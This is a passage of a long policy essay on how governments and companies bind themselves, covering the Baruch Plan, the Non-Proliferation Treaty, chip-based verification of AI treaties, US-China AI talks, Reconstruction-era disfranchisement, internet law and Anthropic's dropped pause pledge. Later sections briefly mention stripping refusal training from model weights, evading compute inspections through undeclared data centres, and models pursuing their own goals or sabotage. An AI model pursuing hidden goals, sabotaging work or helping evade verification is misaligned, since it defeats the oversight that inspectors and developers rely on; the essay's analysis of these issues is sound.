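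Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on December 1, where EPIC's director also wanted Congress to build on the strongest state laws. Schruers still wanted one national approach. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give catastrophic risks to the federal government.

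Trahan's full text has not appeared. Someone would also have to decide when a state law counts as stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Congress meets in January with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

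## What states agreed after major wars and after the atomic bomb

Congress could bind every AI developer in the United States, but not a developer in Hangzhou. States can limit one another only by agreement, and no court above them can force a government to keep its agreements. The commitment problem is therefore harder between states than it was between the Stuart kings and their lenders. The most ambitious agreements have come after major wars, when one state was much stronger than the rest. In 1945 the strongest state also had a new weapon that no other state could make.

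### Why a victor might limit itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry considers what a state should do with the lead in power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or accept rules that restrain it. Ikenberry thinks accepting rules often serves the state best because its lead will not last. Weaker states will accept an order that suits the leading state if they get some protection from domination and abandonment, and they may keep to it after the lead has shrunk.

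A simple example, which is not Ikenberry's, shows why both sides might agree. Suppose two states divide $100 billion every decade, and fighting over it costs each of them $10 billion. In the first decade the stronger state can seize $70 billion, which leaves it with $60 billion after the cost of fighting. By the second decade its rival has recovered, so the stronger state can seize only $40 billion and is left with $30 billion. If they instead agree to split the money 55–45 in both decades, the stronger state gets $110 billion in total instead of $90 billion, and the weaker one gets $90 billion instead of $70 billion.

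However, each state will at one point be tempted to break the agreement. In the first decade, the stronger state could get $60 billion by breaking it, compared with $55 billion by keeping it. In the second, the weaker state could get $50 billion by breaking it, compared with $45 billion by keeping it. The agreement will last only if breaking it costs a state at least another $5 billion.

Ikenberry thinks institutions can give states more to lose by leaving an agreement. Allies lose a lot by leaving when they share a military command and their companies have invested relying on common rules. He also thinks democracies make more believable promises, because foreigners can watch them decide and lobby their legislatures, and because a new government cannot easily undo a treaty.

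### Three settlements compared

| | How unequal power was | What the leading state gave up | How long the settlement held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain had the most money and the strongest navy, but Russia had the largest army | Britain returned many captured colonies and promised to consult its allies | The congresses stopped after 1822, but the great powers did not fight one another until the Crimean War of the 1850s |
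| 1919 | The United States had the largest economy and had lent its allies about $10 billion | Almost nothing, because the Senate rejected the treaty | Twenty years |
| 1945 | The United States made close to half of the world's manufactured goods and alone had the atomic bomb | It promised to defend Western Europe, gave about $13 billion in aid and sold foreign governments gold at a fixed price | The gold promise ended in 1971, but the NATO alliance still exists |

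In November 1815 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to meet regularly, and three years later they let defeated France join them. Britain would not help the others put down revolutions abroad, and it soon stopped taking part. Peace among these powers outlasted the meetings by three decades, so the meetings can explain only part of it.

Woodrow Wilson offered much more in 1919. Members of his League of Nations would promise to protect one another against attack. The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where many senators wanted to limit that promise. Wilson told his supporters to reject the treaty with those limits, and the final vote in March 1920 was 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds. France had moderated its demands on Germany partly in return for a separate American guarantee, which the Senate never approved either. France then tried to protect itself by keeping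 Germany weak, and in 1923 it sent troops into the Ruhr to collect reparations. Ikenberry would expect a weaker state to behave this way when it fears that the leading state will abandon it.

After 1945 the United States accepted real limits on its power, but it kept a veto in the United Nations Security Council and the largest share of votes in the International Monetary Fund. The Soviet Union stayed out of most of the new economic institutions, so the settlement that Ikenberry admires covered only part of the world.

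The comparison fits his theory fairly well, since both the lead and the restraint were greatest in 1945. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of institutions from the other differences between them. One very large difference is that Western Europe and the United States had a common enemy after 1945.

### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and national interest, think institutions only reflect who is strong. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, Western Europe accepted American leadership because it feared the Soviet army, and states would stop following the rules once power or interests changed.

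Some of the record supports this. President Nixon ended the US promise to sell gold for dollars in 1971, when it had become expensive to keep. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Since 2019 it has prevented the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of judges.

NATO is harder for realists to explain. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, predicted in 1993 that it would last only some years without the Soviet Union, but it has since roughly doubled its membership. Rules have sometimes restrained even the United States. In 2003 President Bush dropped tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them, though the European Union's readiness to retaliate also mattered. Institutions seem to add a moderate penalty for breaking an agreement. In the example, that penalty would be enough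 if the gain from breaking the agreement were $5 billion, but far too small if it were $50 billion.

### The plan to put the bomb under international ownership

The atomic bomb shifted power through technology, and some American officials knew the shift would be short-lived. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how a proposal to give up the American atomic monopoly became official policy less than two years later.

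A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a reactor or enrichment plant that makes fuel can also make material for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Governments could still use atomic energy for power and research under licence. If inspectors then found a national enrichment plant, it would be a violation whatever its owners intended.

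The experts also planned for the authority's collapse. It would spread its plants among countries so that if each government seized those on its own soil, none would gain a decisive advantage. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to rely on openness and cooperation before punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told its Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, in a speech that Williams (2005) quotes. Baruch had changed the plan in several ways:

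- Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium, under the authority's inspection.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.
- The first step would be a survey of each country's uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only in the later stages.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, which reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

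### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps was the most obvious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, about which Americans knew little. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have left halfway through with the information and all its bombs.

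Gromyko's sequence had the same defect for the United States, which would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

Inspection was a further obstacle. The United States needed enough access to be sure that no secret bomb project existed, but Stalin thought such access would endanger his state. American bombers could use a list of Soviet plants as a list of targets. No treaty can satisfy both sides if one needs more inspection than the other can safely allow.

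The veto probably mattered less than the speeches about it suggested. The final sanction against a great power was war, which it could resist under any voting rule.

Stalin might well have refused any agreement. After Hiroshima he committed the Soviet Union fully to building its own bomb, and he believed that he could catch up or offset the gap with his larger army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides with roughly equal forces, might have allowed an agreement. They acknowledge that their account of the Soviet side draws on much thinner research than their account of the American side.

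American support was weak as well. Officials thought the bomb made up for their small army in Europe, and many expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he doubted that the Soviet Union had enough good uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

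This qualifies Ikenberry's argument. A leading state gains by binding itself only if it expects its lead to shrink, and in 1946 the people who expected that were mostly scientists.

The scientists' plan also assumed that the authority could "denature" uranium, treating it so that it would run a power station but not explode, which turned out to be impossible. A treaty built on denaturing would have sent dangerous material to countries that everyone thought were safe. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi describes how Lilienthal came to think that he and the other experts had misunderstood atomic energy because of what they already believed about society and the world.

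### The narrower bargain of 1957 and 1968

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use atomic energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to spread the technology and check that nobody used it to make weapons. It did not own the world's uranium or nuclear plants.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added a bargain between two unequal classes of state. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and in return got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament "in good faith".

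The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no inspectors of its own, so it requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. These states declare how much they have, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, and use seals and cameras to find out whether any has gone missing. The agency tries to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, before anyone could make a weapon from it. Nobody verifies whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty are moving towards disarmament.

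At first the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test dust and soil for traces of undeclared work, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

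Punishment is the weakest part of the treaty. The agency can report a violator to the Security Council, where the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons each have a veto. In 1992 its inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and three years later it tested a bomb.

### Whether the treaty slowed proliferation

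President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

These numbers overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that did not want the bomb had little reason not to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each country was to join treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result is helpful, though no statistical method can fully determine what a government secretly wanted.

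South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under pressure from its ally, the United States, which was threatening to withdraw support if it continued its weapons programme. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as the Cold War ended and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its records to see whether it had accounted for its nuclear material. The treaty gave such countries a way to prove that they had given up nuclear weapons. It probably also made the decision easier, since each could see that its neighbours were under inspection.

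Washington and Moscow could not agree in 1946 to limit themselves, but by 1968 both wanted few other countries to have the bomb, which made agreement easier. They limited their own missiles only in 1972, in an agreement that each could verify by satellite without admitting inspectors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published while American negotiators were preparing for the next round of talks, presents the failure of 1946 as a lesson for those negotiators.

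### What an AI inspector could count

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make, gives off radiation and cannot be copied. An AI treaty would need an equivalent ingredient to control.

| | How an inspector could count it | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Weigh and sample it at declared plants | Material from secret plants |
| AI chips | Record them at the factory and visit the data centres | Chips sold before the treaty, smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing |
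| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Ask the developer to declare them | Any copy |
| Algorithms | No practical way | Ideas that engineers remember or publish |

Chips are the best candidate. A handful of factories make the advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. By contrast, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized drive. A treaty could require developers to guard their weights, but an inspector could never confirm that nobody had copied them.

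Even when inspectors know where the chips are, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions from outside. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the weights it is working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show that their records came from a declared training run, partly by repeating short stretches of it.

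A fairly small number of random checks can be enough. If 1 chip in 100 had worked on a secret run, and its record showed this, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip about 95 percent of the time. But chips would have to keep records that their owner could not alter, and the sample would have to be drawn from every data centre. If a government left one building off the list, inspectors would never sample the chips there. Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors in this way for years, at sites it had not declared.

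Better algorithms would make training easier to hide. A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. An agency that began by watching a few dozen sites would eventually have to watch thousands, or accept that its limit only delayed dangerous models.

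A delay could still be valuable if governments used it. Counting chips would work best for a few-year agreement on the largest training runs, and rather badly for a permanent ban on a particular AI capability.

### Proposals for an AI agency

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The atomic agency's inspectors work under a treaty that forbids specific activities. Before an AI agency could do similar work, governments would need to agree on what it should look for.

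*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that a single international body develop the most advanced AI and that everyone else stop. The attraction is the same as that of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, since any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the United States and China would have to hand over their most valuable industry, which is owned largely by private investors. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled and paid for nearly all early nuclear work, and that its commercial value was still uncertain. States refused international control even under those conditions, so they are unlikely to accept it now.

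Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a more modest design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose own regulators enforce common standards, as already happens in aviation, and members would refuse to trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. These trade restrictions would give smaller states a reason to join, and members could impose them without a Security Council vote. They would be weakest against a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market, as China increasingly does.

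The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered its weaker members something they wanted. An AI version might promise them access to powerful models or computing in return for not training their own. But the same AI model is often both useful and dangerous. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a little like denaturing uranium, but anyone who has the weights can usually remove that training. It would therefore be safer for a treaty to let members use a model through a supervised service than to give them the weights.

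Any of these designs would revive the argument over who goes first. A full list of Chinese data centres would help an American agency check compliance with a treaty, but it would also show the Commerce Department where its export controls were failing. The two governments could reduce this risk by taking small steps at the same time, such as each admitting inspectors to one data centre. Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difficulty. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from extra warheads, so it can accept a limit on them, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

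### The US-China dialogue

The talks between the two leading AI powers are far from any of this. On September 20, 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue and said it was part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

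Days later Xi Jinping visited Washington, and he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders would call AI "super intelligence". Chinese statements continued to call it artificial intelligence.

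An incident channel could be useful even without inspections. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without anyone ordering the attack, the US government would want to explain this before China retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline needs someone at each end who knows what has happened, and a government may learn of an AI incident only when a company reports it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would answer. Different officials might need to handle a stolen model and a market crash.

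Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limit. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

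The understanding would be very hard to verify. An inspector can weigh plutonium but cannot see whether an officer considered a target or just followed the software's recommendation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check. The understanding may still affect how each army writes its rules, since generals on both sides have reason to fear a war started by a software error.

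The promised exchange was due on November 27, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No account of it seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible next subject, because each country could impose such duties on its own companies without first agreeing on how to inspect the other's.

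Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence may also make him less willing to give anything up, as similar confidence did with Baruch's colleagues.

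After the summit, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China was "probably many years behind". He may be right, although Groves was just as sure about Soviet uranium. While China still depends on foreign chips, the United States could offer to relax its controls in exchange for inspection. Washington has so far kept that offer out of the talks, and it will be worth less each year as Chinese factories improve. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

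## Reforms that were reversed or never came

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb, but the southern American states stopped Black men from voting while the Fifteenth Amendment was still in the Constitution. The amendment, adopted in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, yet by 1904 Louisiana had almost no Black voters. A law can fail without being repealed because powerful people work around it, or because the world changes and nobody updates it, as happened with American internet law.

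### How an elite can lose the law and keep control

Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model assumed that once the poor have the vote, nobody can take it back. Their *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) drops that assumption. In the new model, an elite that loses de jure power can compensate by buying more de facto power, for instance by bribing officials, taking over political parties or paying armed men.

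In each period the elite and the workers compete for control. The winner decides whether employers can hold wages down and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. The elite's strength depends on how much its members spend. The workers' strength depends on how well they organise, which varies unpredictably, and democracy gives them a fixed advantage.

Workers could spend money on politics too, but it rarely pays them to. Suppose low wages transfer $100,000 a year from 1,000 workers to ten planters. Each planter gains $10,000 and each worker loses $100, so a planter has far more reason to spend on politics.

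Suppose also that without democracy the planters spend $1,000 between them, which gives them a 75 percent chance of control. Workers then get the vote, an advantage that costs the planters $2,000 to match. In the model, the planters now spend $3,000 and still have a 75 percent chance. Each planter keeps spending until another dollar buys him less than a dollar's worth of extra control. Control is worth the same to him with or without democracy, so he stops at the same odds. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*.

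Giving workers a somewhat stronger vote can even improve the planters' odds of ending democracy. The planters then lose more per year under democracy, so they spend more to end it. But if the workers' advantage is large enough, the spending is no longer worthwhile, and the planters may give up and let democracy last.

In another version, the constitution is harder to overturn than wage policy. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets the economic rules it wants, which Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

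These results depend on the model's details. The elite's odds stay exactly the same only if its money works as well in a democracy as it did before. If elections make bribery or intimidation less effective, the vote shifts power to the workers. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore suggest supporting a new right to vote by making it harder to control elections through force or money, and by reducing what the elite can gain from controlling them.

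### Reconstruction and its end

The United States tried the first of these during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Southern legislatures, which only white men had elected, quickly passed laws to keep Black workers on the plantations. Mississippi required them to have written proof of a job every January and let anyone arrest a worker who left before his contract ended.

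In 1867 Congress put ten southern states under military command and required them to let Black men vote. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 made everyone born in the country a citizen and promised equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth followed two years later. Around 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction.

White groups such as the Ku Klux Klan attacked Black voters and their allies. Congress made conspiring to carry out such attacks a federal crime, and in 1871 President Ulysses Grant sent troops to South Carolina and let them hold suspects without trial in nine counties. Hundreds of arrests broke the Klan there. Violence became a less effective way to win elections, but only while the federal government was willing to keep acting.

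That willingness faded after an economic crash in 1873. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of men who had taken part in killing dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private individuals. The next year President Rutherford Hayes ordered the troops guarding the statehouses in Louisiana and South Carolina back to their barracks, and the last Republican governments in the South fell.

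Congress did much less to weaken the planters economically. In January 1865, General William Sherman set aside land along the south-eastern coast for freed families, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to its former owners later that year. Most freed people ended up farming a planter's land for a share of the crop. The planters kept the wealth that pays for de facto power and still gained a great deal from cheap labour.

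### Writing disfranchisement into law

Many Black men went on voting after 1877, so white Democrats had to use fraud and violence again at each election. From 1890 they turned to voting requirements, which were more permanent. Mississippi's new constitution required voters to pay a $2 poll tax and to either read a passage of the constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. The requirements did not mention race, and in 1898 the Supreme Court let them stand. Congress had by then stopped resisting. The Senate abandoned a bill for federal supervision of elections in 1891, and Congress repealed most of the earlier enforcement laws in 1894.

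Louisiana followed in 1898. Voters had to meet an educational or property requirement, unless they or their father or grandfather had been able to vote at the start of 1867, when no Black man in the state could. Men had to use this "grandfather clause" before September 1, 1898, according to the text in History Matters. Thomas Semmes, who headed the convention's judiciary committee, described the aim as white supremacy "to the extent to which it could be legally and Constitutionally done".

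The Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898* reports that about 130,000 Black voters were registered before the new constitution and 5,000 by 1900. SimpleStudy's *Excluding Black Voters (Edexcel A-Level History)* dates the first figure to 1896 and gives 1,342 for 1904, a fall of 99 percent. An earlier law had made every voter register again from 1897, so the constitution did not cause the whole fall.

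The same rules also restricted the votes of disadvantaged white people who had joined the Populists, a farmers' movement that opposed the ruling Democrats, according to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century* reports that officials quickly adjusted rules that excluded too many white voters.

*The Disfranchisement of the Negro* (Love, 1899) called this an assault "under the forms of law". Courts offered little help. When a Black Alabaman asked the Supreme Court in 1903 to order officials to register him and others, Justice Holmes refused. He wrote that if the white population was determined to keep Black people from voting, adding names to a list would not stop it, and that relief had to come from the political branches.

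Acemoglu and Robinson use the South as their main illustration. Plantations, low wages and limits on workers' movement survived the end of slavery, and the region stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. But invariance overstates the continuity. Planters could no longer sell a worker's children, and Black illiteracy fell from about 80 percent in 1870 to 45 percent in 1900. The planters also won when the federal government stopped opposing them, not simply by outspending their former slaves, and the model contains no outside government.

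Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England in 1688, where they say Parliament changed economic institutions along with political ones, for example by abolishing trading monopolies. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Parliament sold the monopoly on trade with India ten years later. But English merchants and landowners had their own money and could defend what they had won, while most freed people had neither land nor savings.

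### What the Voting Rights Act added

The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915. The ruling did not restore anyone's vote in Louisiana, since the white men who needed the clause had already registered in 1898. The state kept a complicated registration form, which people had to complete "without assistance", according to Clearinghouse, an archive of civil rights cases.

From 1957 Congress let the Justice Department sue officials who discriminated against voters. Each lawsuit took months or years and covered one county or state, and officials who lost could often switch to a new test. About 31.7 percent of Louisiana's Black adults were registered to vote in 1956 and 31.8 percent in 1965.

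The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 made three changes:

- It suspended literacy tests in any state or county that had used one and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 election. Nobody had to prove that officials had meant to discriminate.
- Those places could not change any voting rule until the attorney general or a federal court in Washington approved it.
- The federal government could send its own officials to register voters.

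The Fifteenth Amendment had always let Congress pass a law like the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But for most of a century, enforcement depended on victims and prosecutors, who had to find a violation, prove it and start again when the state changed its rules. Under the 1965 act, a covered state had to wait for federal officials to review a new voting rule before using it, so it could no longer gain by delaying. Congress had made a similar change for railroads in 1906, when it let the Interstate Commerce Commission's orders take effect during an appeal.

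By 1967, Black voter registration had risen from under 7 percent to almost 60 percent in Mississippi and from about 32 to 59 percent in Louisiana. Other changes had made the Voting Rights Act easier to pass. Black families who had moved to northern cities could vote there, and in March 1965 television viewers saw police beat marchers in Selma, Alabama. Machines had also begun to pick most of the cotton, so planters gained less from controlling labour. This is one of the conditions under which Acemoglu and Robinson expect reform to last. Even so, registration in Louisiana had barely moved for nine years and then almost doubled in two, which is hard to explain without the act.

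In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the act's formula for deciding which places needed approval, because Congress still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. States that had needed approval could then change their rules at once, and opponents again had to sue afterwards.

### An internet law that outlived its industry

American internet law is an example of drift. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which ran online message boards, could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy screened posts, so the court treated it like a newspaper that chooses what to print. Four years earlier another court had protected CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts, from liability. Under these rulings, an online service was safer from lawsuits if it removed nothing.

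Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Its first main rule bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. Its second lets services remove material they find objectionable, if they act in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply. In 1997 an appeals court extended the protection to services that knew a post was defamatory and left it up, which the law's wording did not clearly require.

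Congress wrote this law for message boards, but it also came to protect companies that chose what each user saw and sold advertisements based on what they knew about that user. *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* (Khoo, 2026) describes how Facebook began ranking posts in 2006 and 2007 in ways that rewarded content people reacted to, even if it was misleading. In 2007 the government let Google buy DoubleClick, the largest company in advertising technology.

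Courts have not settled how far this protection goes. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023. The next year an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

The House approved the provision by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, before Google or Facebook existed. Khoo argues that a small group of self-interested people forced bad policy on the public at every step, but this cannot be right about the first. Lobbying is a better explanation for what came later, when Congress left the law almost unchanged. That later period resembles captured democracy, except that the rule came first and helped create the wealth later used to defend it.

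### Why Congress passed no general law

Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, and in 2018 it allowed some lawsuits against websites over sex trafficking. It came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. California's leaders objected that the bill would override their state's stronger law, and members disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. The House never voted on the bill. A new version failed in 2024 over similar disputes. The argument over state AI laws has been largely similar.

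A bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products passed a Senate committee by 16 votes to 6 in 2022, but the companies lobbied heavily against it and it never reached a vote in the full Senate. The two parties wanted opposite changes to Section 230, because many Republicans thought platforms removed too much content and many Democrats thought they removed too little. Each party could block the other's bill, so the companies only had to defend the existing law.

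Defenders of light regulation think this was mostly fortunate. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that American companies came to dominate the internet largely because Congress and the courts protected them from lawsuits. A new website with a million users cannot check every post, and a few defamation suits could ruin it. Facebook can afford thousands of moderators, so repealing Section 230 might hurt its smaller rivals more. After Congress narrowed the protection in 2018, the classifieds site Craigslist closed its personal ads within days because it could not risk liability for them.

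This is a good defence of some protection, but a weaker one of the whole American approach. Since 2000 European law has also protected website operators from liability for users' posts, unless they know a post is illegal and fail to remove it. Europe produced fewer large platforms, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, so the legal difference may explain only part of the gap. Congress could also have protected websites from lawsuits over posts without leaving personal data almost unregulated.

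### What Europe's laws changed

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. People can ask a company to show them the data it holds about them or to delete it. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

The law gave people new rights but also helped some large companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites shared data with 15 percent fewer outside technology companies in the week after the law took effect. The websites mostly dropped smaller companies, and Google's relative position improved. Legal advice costs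 a company much the same however few users it has, so a rule that covers everyone can be hardest on small firms.

Enforcement was slow against the companies that mattered most. Many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most cases against them. Its largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta, came five years after the law took effect.

The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, avoids the first problem because it applies only to a few very large "gatekeepers", including Google, Apple and Meta. They may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine data from different services without consent, and Apple must allow other app stores on iPhones. The European Commission enforces the law itself, and in April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

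It is too early to say how much competition the Digital Markets Act has created. Some makers of small browsers reported many more users after the law required Apple to offer iPhone owners a choice of browser, but they started from very low numbers. Apple also held back some new features in Europe and blamed the law. Early evidence suggests that a regulator can make a dominant company change its product much sooner than it can get customers to switch.

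### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies and governments have already loosened some of their commitments on AI. In September 2023, Anthropic pledged in its first safety policy to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety measures they required. It removed this pledge on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

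In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Washington had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. They add that the pledge created a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to pause. They would have preferred more binding commitments, but think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow.

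The timing also supports a less generous reading, that Anthropic removed a duty when it might soon have had to meet it. On February 10 the company said that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Doing so would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic did continue to examine the danger. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and the new policy requires regular risk reports.

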